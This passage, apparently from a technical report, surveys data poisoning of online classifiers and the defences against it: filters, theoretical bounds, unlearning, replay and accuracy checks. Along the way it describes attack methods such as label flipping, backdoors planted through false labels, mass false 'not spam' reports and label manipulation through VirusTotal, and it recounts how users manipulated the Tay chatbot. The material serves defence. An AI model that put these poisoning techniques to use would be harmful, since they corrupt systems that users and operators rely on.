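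The breast cancer classifier was the hardest to damage and the IMDB classifier the easiest. Under weak filters, the attacker caused more errors on IMDB than there were poisoned examples. The film-review classifiers in Harris's simulations were stable, but Harris's attacker only flipped the labels of existing reviews, each of which contained a few of the 1,000 words. Wang and colleagues describe each review with 100 numbers that can all be nonzero, and their attacker could choose any combination within the limits. Having many features may therefore protect a classifier from flipped labels but not from an attacker who designs the inputs.

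### The need for clean data

The attacker in these experiments could not influence the filter, because Wang and colleagues calculated the centroids from separate clean data. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much this protection matters in batch learning. They combined a centroid limit with the slab rule and trained a linear classifier on the examples that passed. When the filter used the true centroids, none of their attacks raised the error rate on MNIST above 4%, even when they added 30% poisoned data. When they calculated the centroids from the poisoned data, the error rate reached 40%.

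Even when the filter used clean centroids, 3% poisoned data raised the error rate on IMDB from 12% to 23%. Steinhardt and colleagues explain that IMDB's many irrelevant features give an attacker more room within the limits. They also show that the dataset's centroids are close together, so a filter has to be very strict to separate the classes.

More elaborate filters have the same weakness. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five kinds, including ones that look for isolated examples or for examples that the trained model fits badly. By designing the poisoned examples together, the attacker could make each one look normal. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. Koh and colleagues assumed the attacker knows the clean training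 data and the test set, which few real attackers would.

A filter based on old clean data, like a test on old held-out data, can reject correct examples after drift. If new spam averages (0.5, 1), the slab rule in the earlier example rejects most of it. The operator could recalculate the centroids from accepted examples, as a nearest centroid classifier does, but an attacker could then shift the limits gradually. It is safer to add new examples that someone has checked, as with a golden dataset.

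Strict limits also remove some kinds of clean examples more than others. In the two-feature example, the slab rule rejects every message whose first feature is between −1 and 1. These are the ambiguous messages near the boundary, and a classifier that never learns from them may place the boundary badly.

### Guarantees against attackers who adapt

Experiments with known attacks can't show that a cleverer attacker would fail. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate an upper limit on the damage from any attacker who watches the weights and responds to them. In their model, the attacker controls each new example with a fixed probability, and each input vector has length at most 1. The classifier is linear, and a penalty on large weights pulls them slightly towards zero at every step.

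Their method gives each possible weight vector w a number V(w). In the long run, V can't keep rising or falling, so its average change is zero. The average loss therefore can't exceed the largest value, over all weights and poisoned examples, of

loss(w) + expected V after the update − V(w)

A computer then searches for a V that makes this limit as low as possible. Bose and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned. None of their attacks, which included label flipping, did more damage than the calculated limit. An operator can use the limit to choose a learning rate and penalty that make the classifier harder to poison. Bose and colleagues chose theirs on related tasks, such as telling 4 from 9, and then tested them on the target task, such as telling 1 from 7. They have not yet extended the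 method to neural networks.

This result is consistent with the finding that a length cap alone never stops an attack. The attacker in that theorem can submit many examples in a row and cares only about the final weights. Bose and colleagues instead give the attacker turns at random and bound the average loss over a long period, during which clean examples and the penalty keep pulling the weights back.

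Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, make no assumption about who corrupts the updates or why. They bound regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of a fixed set of weights u. Over T examples, their bound is proportional to

‖u‖ · G · (√T + k)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u, G is the largest possible size of the loss's gradient and k measures the total corruption. With the logistic loss, a length cap of R on the inputs ensures that G is at most R. If 1,000 of 10,000 examples are corrupt and each adds one to k, then √T is 100 and k is 1,000, so corruption accounts for most of the bound. The damage grows only in proportion to the corruption, but if an attacker controls a constant share of the stream, the bound on average loss per example doesn't shrink to zero.

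Limiting the size of each corruption is not always enough. Hu and Duan prove that if an attacker poisons a constant share of a model's training batches with changes that are limited in size and average out to zero, a suitable penalty on weight changes guarantees convergence. But their negative result for changes that look like drift holds even when each change is limited in size. This is an argument for filters such as the slab rule, which restrict the direction of updates as well as their size.

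Three papers from 2026 let the classifier decline to make a prediction. The attacker may insert any number of inputs, but every label is correct, as with a trusted labeller. Wrong predictions always count as errors, while declining counts only if the input was clean. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner can make few errors of either kind if it knows the distribution of clean inputs. For a linear classifier with two features and a million examples, the bound is 144 mistakes, and the learner wrongly declines at most twice on average.

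Without that knowledge, the guarantees are much weaker. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that for some very simple sets of possible rules, every learner must make on the order of √T errors, or about 1,000 in a million examples. For linear classifiers with two features, they achieve roughly T^(2/3), or 10,000. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, cover linear classifiers with any number of features against adaptive attackers, but their bound grows as T^(3/4), and steeply with the number of features. These figures leave out constants and slower-growing factors, which can be enormous. Blanchard and colleagues improve the dependence on T, but their bound for linear classifiers includes the number of features times log T, all raised to the fifth power. With ten features and a million examples,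 that comes to about 50 billion, so the bound is not useful for a stream of that length.

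## The case for retraining on vetted data

Filters and tests let some bad examples through, and restoring an earlier checkpoint removes the effect of good examples along with the bad. If a spam filter has received 10,000 reports since its last good checkpoint, 500 of them false, a rollback also erases what it learned from the 9,500 correct reports, including any about new kinds of spam. The false reports are still in the operator's records, so the damage returns if anyone trains on those records again. On this view, the operator also has to identify the bad examples, remove them and train on the rest to complete the repair.

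The operator can train a new classifier from scratch on all the vetted data, or restore a checkpoint and replay only the good examples recorded after it. Both methods produce the same weights if the classifier learns from each example once, in order, and the checkpoint is older than the first bad example.

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular examples from a trained model. Much of the research responds to privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. Removal is exact if it produces the same model as training without those examples, and approximate if it produces a model that is only similar.

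### Subtracting examples from counts and averages

Naive Bayes and nearest centroid classifiers allow exact removal without any retraining. When a user reported the message containing "prize" and "meeting", the spam counts in the two-word filter rose to ten messages, seven with "prize" and two with "meeting". If the report turns out to be false, the operator subtracts one from each count. For a nearest centroid classifier, the operator reverses the update:

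c ← (n·c − x) / (n − 1)

With n = 10, c = (0.70, 0.20) and x = (1, 1), the spam centroid returns to (0.67, 0.11). The correction is still exact if thousands of other messages have arrived since, because the order of examples doesn't affect a sum. When there are only two classes, a message wrongly assigned to one must belong to the other, so the operator can add it there and lose no data.

The same approach would repair SpamBayes after a dictionary attack. Once the operator subtracts the 101 attack messages from the counts, the score of "quarterly" falls from 0.67 back to 0.04. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method by Cao and Yang that extends the idea to other learning algorithms. The method rewrites the algorithms as sums, so that removing an example changes only a few totals.

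Subtracting mislabeled examples is no longer exact if the classifier's earlier state affected which examples it was trained on. Suppose a filter rejects examples that are too far from the current centroids. A false label that moved a centroid may also have changed which later examples the filter accepted. The operator would then have to rerun the filter on every submitted example, including those it rejected.

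### Why a perceptron needs replay

A perceptron's weights are also a sum of updates, but removing one example can change which later examples it misclassifies. Suppose a perceptron has a single weight that starts at 1, and it predicts −1 when its score is 0. It receives one poisoned example and then two clean ones.

| Example | What happened | Replay without the poisoned example |
|---|---|---|
| x = 2, y = −1 (poisoned) | Score 2, wrong, weight becomes −1 | Left out, weight stays at 1 |
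| x = 1, y = +1 | Score −1, wrong, weight becomes 0 | Score 1, right, weight stays at 1 |
| x = 1, y = +1 | Score 0, wrong, weight becomes 1 | Score 1, right, weight stays at 1 |

The poisoned example lowered the weight by 2, so subtracting its update from the final weight gives 1 + 2 = 3. Replaying the training without that example gives 1. The two clean examples caused updates only because the poisoned one had lowered the weight, and those updates had already reversed the damage. Subtraction keeps those updates and reverses the damage again.

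The difference can change predictions. If the perceptron has a second feature with a weight of −2, an input whose features both equal 1 scores −1 after replay and +1 after subtraction. Online gradient descent has the same problem because the size of each step depends on the current weights.

Replay can start just before the first bad example that caused an update, because nothing earlier changes. It takes little compute for a small classifier. Replaying 100,000 examples through a perceptron with 1,000 weights takes roughly 100 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second. A user of Harris and Waggoner's public classifier could do this at home with the examples stored on the blockchain.

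For larger models, an operator can reduce the computation needed for retraining by splitting the training data into parts beforehand, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions. A bad example then affects only one model. Cao and colleagues point out that this saves little computation when the bad examples are spread over many parts. An operator could limit the spread by sending everything from one contributor to the same part, though an attacker with many accounts would still reach most parts.

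### Replay after an attack on power-grid controllers

Haider, Nadeem and Rahman (2026), in *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, judge other repairs against rollback followed by replay, which they treat as the exact repair. They trained neural networks to control electric-car chargers and solar panels on a simulated power grid. For 50 rounds of training, starting at round 900, an attacker replaced the correct labels with harmful ones, such as an instruction to charge at full power regardless of conditions. For the exact repair, Haider and colleagues restored the checkpoint from just before the attack and repeated those 50 rounds with clean data.

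They compared this with gradient ascent, a common form of approximate removal. This method first changes the weights to increase the model's error on the poisoned examples, then trains the model on clean ones. The table shows how often the controllers' outputs broke a physical limit, averaged over the two kinds of controller.

| Controller | Outputs that broke a limit |
|---|---|
| Never attacked | 0.8% |
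| Poisoned | 34.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 18.7% |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for breaking limits | 1.4% |
| Training split into four parts | 3.9% |
| Rollback and replay | 2.8% |
| Full retraining | 0.9% |

Plain gradient ascent made the controllers forget the harmful labels, but it moved them to other bad outputs. The charger controller, for example, often set a power that didn't equal voltage times current. A controller has countless possible wrong outputs, so moving it away from one does little to move it toward a right one. This matters less for a classifier with two classes, because the only alternative to the wrong label is the right one.

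Rollback and replay did slightly worse than full retraining, perhaps because the replayed controllers had trained for only 950 rounds instead of 3,000. Repairing the charger controller this way took two seconds, compared with 38 for Haider and colleagues' own method, which uses a penalty. However, they put the controllers into use as soon as the attack ended, so there were no honest examples from after the attack to preserve. The experiment therefore supports replay as a fast and accurate repair, but it didn't test replay's main advantage over a plain rollback. Replay also requires a clean checkpoint and the attack's start date, and Haider and colleagues warn that operators of such systems often discover attacks weeks or months late.

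### Recovery when contributors keep their own data

In federated learning, the server that combines contributors' updates never sees their examples, so it can't retrain on them itself. Retraining from scratch means asking every remaining contributor to repeat their training, often on a phone. Cao and colleagues' system, FedRecover, avoids most of this repeated work by storing each contributor's update and the shared model's weights from every round. Once someone has identified the malicious contributors, the server restarts from the initial weights without them.

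Reusing the honest contributors' stored updates unchanged doesn't work. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, it produced models that were little better than random guessing. The reason is much the same as with the perceptron, because honest contributors calculated those updates in response to weights that the attacker had already altered. FedRecover instead estimates what each contributor would have sent in response to the repaired weights:

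new update ≈ old update + H · (repaired weights − old weights)

The matrix H describes how a contributor's update changes as the weights change, and the server estimates it from recent exact updates. To stop errors from accumulating, the server requests exact updates from contributors in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, the last five rounds, and whenever an estimate is unusually large. Over 2,000 rounds, the scheduled requests cover about 220 rounds, or 11%, which is consistent with the average reduction of 88% in contributors' work that Cao and colleagues report.

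In one test on MNIST, 40 of 100 contributors planted a backdoor, a pattern that makes the model assign any image containing it to a class the attacker chose. FedRecover and retraining from scratch both reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 1%, with an error rate of 7% on ordinary images. A rollback wouldn't have helped because the malicious contributors attacked in every round, so only the initial weights were clean.

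FedRecover used up to 200 gigabytes of storage in the experiments, and Cao and colleagues estimate that a system with a million contributors, each taking part in 100 rounds, would need about 100 terabytes for a fairly small network. They also prove that the recovered model stays close to the retrained one, but the proof assumes a condition on the loss function that neural networks generally don't meet. Logistic loss with a penalty on large weights does meet it, so the guarantee suits linear classifiers better than the networks in the experiments.

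*PDLRecover* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to networks of contributors without a central server. Contributors split their updates into secret shares, which reveal nothing about an individual update unless enough people pool them. In tests with 200 contributors, 10 to 60 of them malicious, the recovered models were about one to two percentage points less accurate than retrained ones, and recovery took about a third less time than retraining. Contributors calculated exact updates in only about 8% of the rounds, so the estimates and secret shares evidently took up much of the time this saved.

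Li and colleagues also obtained worse results for FedRecover than its inventors, Cao and colleagues. On FashionMNIST, Li and colleagues measured 85.8% accuracy for FedRecover and 94.9% for retraining, while Cao and colleagues had found the two methods similar. The groups used different networks and numbers of contributors, so the accuracy of estimated updates may depend heavily on the setting. Li and colleagues mention another successor, by Jiang and colleagues, that saves time and memory by storing only selected information and rolling the model back partway.

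### Does approximate removal get rid of poisoning?

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight approximate unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computing time of the original training. They tested the methods on GPT-2, a language model they trained to judge film reviews, and on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. No method matched retraining against every kind of attack.

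An indiscriminate attack with 1,250 poisoned training images left the image classifier with 69.6% accuracy. Retraining raised this to 89.2%, and continuing to train on the clean images raised it to 86.7%. Two other methods, including gradient ascent, left the classifier no more accurate than random guessing. But continued training typically failed to remove targeted attacks, even when overall accuracy was close to normal.

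Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked on linear models. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the change takes more steps. They also move the weights in directions that clean examples hardly affect. In a perceptron spam filter, for example, an attacker might cause 100 messages that contain a competitor's product name to be labelled as spam, which gives the name a large positive weight. Training on clean messages without that name never changes its weight. Replay avoids the problem because it never makes the false updates.

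Later work has mostly narrowed this finding. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", accepts it and recommends poisoning as an informative test of whether a method works. *MUBox* (2025) tested removal after label flipping on CIFAR-10 and found that success varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack. One method no longer preserved accuracy when flipped labels increased from 2,500 to 5,000.

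The most favourable evidence for repairing a model without full retraining concerns ordinary labelling errors. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, de Santana and Cordeiro (2026) compared five methods on Food-101N, a set of 310,009 food photographs of which about 20% have wrong labels. The best method gave the known mislabelled examples random new labels and trained briefly on the whole set. It reached 73.1% accuracy, about one percentage point below retraining, and took 41 minutes instead of 422. This is consistent with Pawelczyk and colleagues, who got fairly good results against indiscriminate attacks. But an operator who looks only at overall accuracy, as de Santana and Cordeiro did, could miss a targeted attack that survived the repair.

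De Santana and Cordeiro also found that removing bad data can make a model worse. When they replaced 30% of the CIFAR-10 images with randomly labelled pictures that belonged to none of the ten classes, the model scored 95.1%. Retraining without the irrelevant pictures reduced this to 93.8%. They suggest that even wrongly labelled pictures help a network learn useful visual features. A perceptron that uses a fixed list of words as features would not benefit in this way, because it does not learn features.

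Retraining can fail if the list of bad examples is incomplete. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, attackers manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining didn't remove the harm even when the defenders had identified 80% of the manipulated examples. An approximate method that weakens the parameters most closely tied to known bad examples did remove one kind of backdoor when only 10% of the manipulated examples had been identified. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved on this method and reduced its average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

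Such methods can work from a partial list because all the examples in a backdoor attack share the same pattern. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) explains that random false labels have no common pattern, so a network has to memorise them one by one. But a partial list is more useful against random flips in a perceptron. If 1,000 of 10,000 labels are false and the operator removes 800 of them, the share of false labels falls from 10% to about 2%. The accuracy at which clean and poisoned updates balance then rises from 90% to about 98%.

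Mozafari and colleagues also propose a repair for operators who no longer have the training data. They train the damaged model briefly on new examples with the same kind of corruption, measure how the weights change, and move the damaged model's original weights in the opposite direction. This recovered much of the accuracy lost to false labels and nearly eliminated backdoors. An operator who has kept the data can use replay instead of estimating the corruption's effect. *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that attackers can also interfere with approximate removal by choosing training data that make some methods slow and computationally intensive.

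### What makes data vetted

All these repairs depend on somebody knowing which examples are bad. The most direct way to find out is to check the labels by hand. At 20 seconds per message, 10,000 messages take about 56 hours. A perceptron needs much less checking, because the operator can replay from a clean checkpoint and have a reviewer look only at examples that would change the weights. In the earlier example with 14 updates per 100 messages, this takes about eight hours, and the result is the same as if the reviewer had checked everything. The reviewer has to work during the replay rather than from the old record of updates, because some false labels that matched the corrupted perceptron's predictions will cause updates in the repaired one.

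Trusting certain sources takes even less work. An operator might keep every example from staff and long-standing users and discard the rest. This wastes honest contributions from newcomers, and it fails if an attacker steals a trusted account or spends months building a good reputation.

Keeping only the examples whose labels agree with the deployed model is also circular. After two false labels, the two-word filter had weights of (0, −1) and classified a message containing only "prize" as legitimate. This check would therefore accept both false labels and reject every correct report of "prize" spam. Training that perceptron further on the accepted examples would change nothing, and a new one trained on them would learn to classify messages as the corrupted one does. The refund rule in Harris and Waggoner's deposit scheme has the same weakness. An operator could compare labels with an older,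 trusted checkpoint instead, but that would reject correct labels after drift.

Dey and Islam's *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) measures how much a corrupted model distorts an audit of its training labels. The attack it studies flips 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 to plant a backdoor, without altering any training images. One version makes the classifier mistake dogs for cats whenever a faint wave pattern covers the image. The audit compares each image's label with the labels of the 20 most similar images and treats disagreement as suspicious.

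The result depended on how the audit measured similarity. Dey and Islam scored the audit by the probability that a random poisoned example looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The audit scored 0.546 when it measured similarity with the poisoned classifier's own internal features. It scored 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen these labels, and 0.995 with features from the same type of classifier trained on clean labels. This last result shows that the poisoned classifier's features were poor because it had learned from the false labels, not because classifiers in general produce poor features.

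A check that closely resembles agreement with the deployed model also did badly. Dey and Islam ranked examples by how poorly the poisoned classifier predicted their labels. An operator using this ranking would have to delete 29,393 clean images to catch 90% of the false labels in the dog-and-cat attack. Comparing each image with the class centroids in DINOv2 features reduced that number to 2,082.

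Dey and Islam then retrained the classifier on the data that passed the centroid audit. In an attack that turned trucks into deer, the audit deleted 2,981 of the 50,000 images, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 0.2%. Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 89.5% to 92.2%, close to the 92.6% of a classifier trained on clean labels. The attacker had flipped only 1,500 labels, so at least 1,481 of the deleted images, about half, were clean. In the dog-and-cat attack, the success rate fell from 94.7% to 24.3%, and about a quarter of the attack's success also remained in two other pairs of classes.

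A higher detection score didn't always lead to a safer classifier. On the dog-and-cat attack, Confident Learning, a widely used method, scored 0.959 and the centroid audit scored 0.951. But when each method deleted the same number of images before retraining, the attack succeeded 67.3% of the time with Confident Learning and 25.7% of the time with the centroid audit. The score covers the whole ranking, but only the examples near the top are deleted. Dey and Islam therefore recommend judging an audit by the retrained model. They also found that an attacker who knows the audit can choose false labels that largely escape it, so operators who expect such an attacker still need people to check some of the examples that pass.

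## How much damage attackers do in systems that keep learning

Checking every update takes computing time or reviewers' time even when nobody attacks, whereas relying on later repairs takes little of either until an attack succeeds. The choice between them therefore depends partly on how often attackers try and how much they reduce the classifier's accuracy. There is fairly good evidence that they try often, but evidence about the damage comes almost entirely from simulations.

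### Attacks on running services

Some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to skew Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", according to Bursztein. They made at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of these made the filter less accurate, or what share of its training data the false reports made up. Gmail combines a large linear classifier with a neural network, a reputation system and other methods, so an attack that skewed one of them might hardly have changed which messages reached people's inboxes.

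*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) examined the same kind of attack at a large webmail provider. Spammers used hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which let their servers keep sending for longer. From four months of votes, the researchers identified 1.1 million accounts that had probably taken part, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Even with a cap of 50 reports per user, those accounts could submit 55 million reports.

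Attackers have used VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus programs and shares the results, to change how antivirus vendors classify files. According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, someone used a program that rewrites code to generate many variants of a common ransomware sample, then uploaded them. Several vendors began to classify the variants as that ransomware, although most of the variants wouldn't run. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, credits the discovery to researchers at McAfee. Classifying broken ransomware as ransomware is fairly harmless, but it would matter more if the vendors' classifiers had also started to flag ordinary files. Neither account gives a figure for that.

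MITRE ATLAS also lists Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with Twitter users. A coordinated group fed it racist language, partly through a command that made it repeat whatever they typed, until it used such language unprompted with other people. Tay generated text rather than classifying it, so the case is little help in estimating how much accuracy a classifier would lose.

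Given these cases, the operator of a popular service should expect attacks. We can't tell from them how much a typical attack achieves, because none of the accounts includes measurements of accuracy before and after an attack.

### False labels in malware detectors

In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues measured what an attack through VirusTotal could do to detectors of Android malware. Developers of these detectors often label a training app as malware if enough of VirusTotal's antivirus programs flag it. Lan and colleagues put small, known malicious files into harmless apps, in a folder where they didn't affect how the apps ran. VirusTotal flagged all 160 of the apps they uploaded, with an average of 13 out of 62 antivirus programs raising an alarm. No program flagged any of the 20,284 apps they repackaged without a malicious file. An attacker can therefore create false labels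 without access to the training data.

Lan and colleagues simulated the rest of the attack to avoid polluting a public service. They trained detectors on about 33,000 apps, half of them harmless, with some of the harmless ones labelled as malware. The table shows how many harmless apps each detector flagged when set to catch 95% of malware. The support vector machine is a linear classifier trained to keep a wide margin between the classes, and the boosted trees combine 3,000 small decision trees.

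| False labels in the training data | Linear support vector machine | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 13.9% |

The damage grew steadily. At this setting, 1% false labels only raised the linear classifier's false alarms from 17 to 22 per 1,000 harmless apps, though Lan and colleagues describe that share as enough for a denial of service. Their description fits better at a much stricter setting, with one false alarm per 1,000, where the neural network's detection rate fell by about 10%.

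A targeted attack needed far fewer examples. In some configurations, five altered copies of a harmless app (0.015% of the training data) were enough to make a detector flag the original as malicious, and the detector's general performance hardly changed. A company could use this attack against a competitor's app. All of these detectors learned in a single batch, so the results measure the harm from a given share of false labels, but not how quickly an online learner would recover.

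### An intrusion detector with a store of past examples

Neural networks that learn new classes tend to forget old ones. One remedy is to keep a store of past examples and mix them into every later round of training. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an attacker gets into that store.

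The detector classifies network connections as normal or as one of seven kinds of attack. It learned from CICIDS2017, a public data set with 1.1 million connections after cleaning, in four rounds that each introduced two classes. Normal traffic appeared only in the first round, so in later rounds the detector trained on it only from a store of past training data. The simulated attacker could edit the store but not the model, and gave every stored example a wrong label. When the store held 1% of the past training data, accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53%. Stores of 5% and 10% gave almost the same result.

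The 1% is the size of the store, and the share of false labels was much larger. By the last round, the store held about 6,800 examples, all with false labels, and there were about 3,500 new examples with correct ones. So two thirds of the labels in that round were false, including every label for the six older classes. The two newest classes make up 0.52% of the test set, so the detector probably recognised those and got nearly everything else wrong. A detector trained without a store also scored 0.52%. The attack removed all the benefit of keeping a store, but this result doesn't show that a few false labels can ruin a classifier.

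Normal traffic never stops in a real network, and Ariffin and colleagues argue that tests should include it in every round. When they included it without an attacker, even a detector with no store scored 77%, about what it would get by recognising only normal traffic and the newest attacks. They didn't test the label flipping under these conditions, but fresh, correctly labelled examples of normal traffic would probably have prevented much of the collapse.

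The researchers also planted a backdoor in the store by changing the packet timing of some examples and labelling them normal. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%. In six of nine measurements, at least 95% of the attacks with that timing were classified as normal traffic. The other three measurements gave impossible rates above 100%, which the researchers attribute to how they counted.

### Online learners for connected devices

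Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, attacked classifiers that learn continuously from a stream. Their system automatically prepares traffic data from networks of connected devices and trains classifiers to recognise attacks. They tested five, all made of decision trees that grow as examples arrive. Two are single trees and the other three combine many trees. The researchers flipped none, 40% or all of the training labels, with these effects on accuracy:

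| Classifier | No flips | 40% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Adaptive random forest | 94.2% | 83.9% | 5.8% |
| Streaming random patches | 93.6% | 28.6% | 5.5% |
| Leveraging bagging | 89.8% | 19.1% | 5.8% |

The single trees probably seem unaffected by flipping 40% of the labels because they assign everything to the more common class. Always choosing that class also scores 94.2%, and the trees' precision is consistent with this explanation. None of the five classifiers scored higher than this on clean data. False labels have little effect on the accuracy of a tree that gives everything the same label, as long as the common class still has the most labels.

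Class imbalance may explain the large falls. If the training data have the same class proportions as the test data, then after 40% of the labels are flipped, about 92% of the examples labelled as the rarer class actually belong to the common one. A classifier that learns from those labels will start assigning common traffic to the rarer class.

Nwokoye and colleagues call 40% a mild attack, but most attackers of a public system could expect to control a far smaller share. They used one data set and didn't repeat the runs, and the table doesn't show where between 0% and 40% the fall begins.

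Their defence was to train on additional examples attacked in the same way. With all labels flipped, it raised the accuracy of streaming random patches from 5.5% to 90.6%, but with clean labels it lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 11.2%. This is probably because the defence also flips labels, which corrects false ones but corrupts clean ones. An operator would have to know that an attack was under way before using it.

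### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

Accuracy fell gradually in the malware detectors and almost completely in the intrusion detector. A mathematical analysis by Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, helps to explain how both can happen. In their model, a "teacher" supplies correct labels and a "student" learns from them online, while an attacker changes the labels on the way. Labels are numbers, so the attacker can move one part of the way from its correct value y to a target y*:

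y′ = (1 − a)·y + a·y*

If the attacker wants to reverse every answer (y* = −y), the student receives the label (1 − 2a)·y. A correct label of 1 becomes 0.2 when a is 0.4 and −0.2 when a is 0.6. A linear student that learns from large batches ends up with the correct weights multiplied by the same factor, 1 − 2a. These weights shrink towards zero as a rises to one half, then reverse direction. Only their direction affects the predicted class, so accuracy stays at 100% until a reaches one half, then drops to zero.

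The attacker's strength determines how large a becomes. Changing labels has a cost, set by a number C, and the attacker weighs this against how far the student remains from the target. In the long run, this means minimising

C·a² + (1 − a)²

which gives a = 1/(1 + C). Margiotta and colleagues measure the attacker's strength as 1/C, so the collapse comes at a strength of 1. At 0.9, a is 0.47 and every prediction is right. At 1.1, a is 0.52 and every prediction is wrong.

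Small batches make the student easier to attack, because the attacker can choose a different change for each example instead of one that works on average for a whole batch. When examples arrive one at a time, an attacker who plans only one step ahead pushes the student's average weights to the halfway point at a strength of one third. The weights also fluctuate more, so average accuracy falls more smoothly as the attacker's strength increases. Margiotta and colleagues found similar patterns when they trained logistic regression and three neural networks on real images, again without defences, although they updated only the last layer of the two largest networks.

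Random flips shrink the weights of the mean classifier by the same factor, 1 − 2a, and the tipping point is again one half. Most attackers can't control that large a share of the labels. If an attacker controls a tenth of the examples in large batches and can only flip labels, the average label falls from 1 to 0.8, which changes no predictions. To bring the average to zero, the attacker would have to submit labels of −9, which a classifier with two classes wouldn't accept. In this model, a sudden collapse requires control of at least half of the labels, as the attacker had in the last round of the intrusion-detection experiment.

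The student in this model learns from every example, fitting the label as a number. A perceptron, which learns only from its mistakes, has no such safe range, as Khardon and Wachman's results at a 5% flip rate illustrate.

### Share, difficulty and time

The damage depends on the attacker's share of the examples that teach the classifier about a particular kind of input, so the attacker's share of the whole stream can be a poor guide. Suppose Gmail users send a million reports in a week, and 10,000 of them, or 1%, are false reports about one spam campaign. If honest users send only 1,100 reports about the same campaign, about 90% of the reports that teach the filter about it are false. The five altered apps in the malware experiment worked in much the same way.

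A task's difficulty matters because it determines how much damage each clean example can repair, as in the theoretical tasks with one and 10,000 features. The choice of features seems to have a similar effect. In Lan and colleagues' experiments, 10% false labels more than tripled the false alarms of the linear classifier, which used hundreds of thousands of features such as permissions and network addresses. With features that summarise how an app's functions call one another, a different classifier's false alarms rose only from 1.2% to 1.6%. That classifier combined many decision trees and had to catch only 90% of malware, so the features may not explain the whole difference.

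The total number of errors also depends on how long the damage lasts. If a filter handles a million messages a day, an attack that lowers its accuracy by two percentage points for 30 days causes 600,000 extra errors, while one that lowers it by ten points for a day causes 100,000. Repairing the filter afterwards can therefore work well against severe attacks that someone notices quickly, but a mild attack that nobody notices may do more harm.

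Bad examples also last longer in systems that store examples for retraining. A perceptron that trains on each example once makes at most one update from a false label, and later examples can counteract it. In a system with a store, the same false label can be used in every round of training, even after a rollback, until somebody removes it. Checks on the examples that enter a store, and on any later changes to them, are therefore more valuable than checks on examples that are used only once.

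## Whether a held-out accuracy check reveals the damage

Rollback depends on somebody noticing the damage, usually by measuring accuracy on a held-out set. The measured accuracy varies by chance, so a small drop may not be a sign of damage. An attack that affects only a few kinds of input may also leave the overall accuracy steady.

### How many examples a check needs

Suppose a spam filter classifies 90% of messages correctly, and its operator tests it on 500 randomly chosen messages with trustworthy labels. The standard error, which measures how far the score typically strays from the true accuracy, is

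√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3 percentage points. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%, the operator should raise the alarm only when the score is at least 1.645 standard errors below 90%, which is about 87.8%.

If an attack lowers the true accuracy to 88%, more than half of such tests will still score above that cut-off. To detect the fall 80% of the time, the operator needs

n = ((1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.88 × 0.12)) / 0.02)² ≈ 1,470

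examples. Here 1.645 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate, 0.842 to the 80% chance of detection, and 0.02 is the size of the fall. The table gives the same calculation for other falls from 90%.

| Accuracy after the attack | Chance that 500 examples reveal it | Examples needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 19% | 5,700 |
| 88% | 44% | 1,470 |
| 85% | 96% | 250 |
| 80% | nearly 100% | 70 |

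A modest held-out set is therefore enough to detect severe damage but not mild damage, which can still cause many errors if it lasts. Labeling 5,700 messages at 20 seconds each takes about 32 hours.

These figures assume the operator already knows the filter's normal accuracy. If the operator has to estimate it from a separate sample, detecting a fall from 90% to 88% takes about 3,000 examples in each of the two samples.

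### Comparing two models on the same examples

The operator can reduce these numbers by running an earlier checkpoint and the current model on the same messages. An unusually hard set of messages lowers both scores, so it has less effect on the difference between them.

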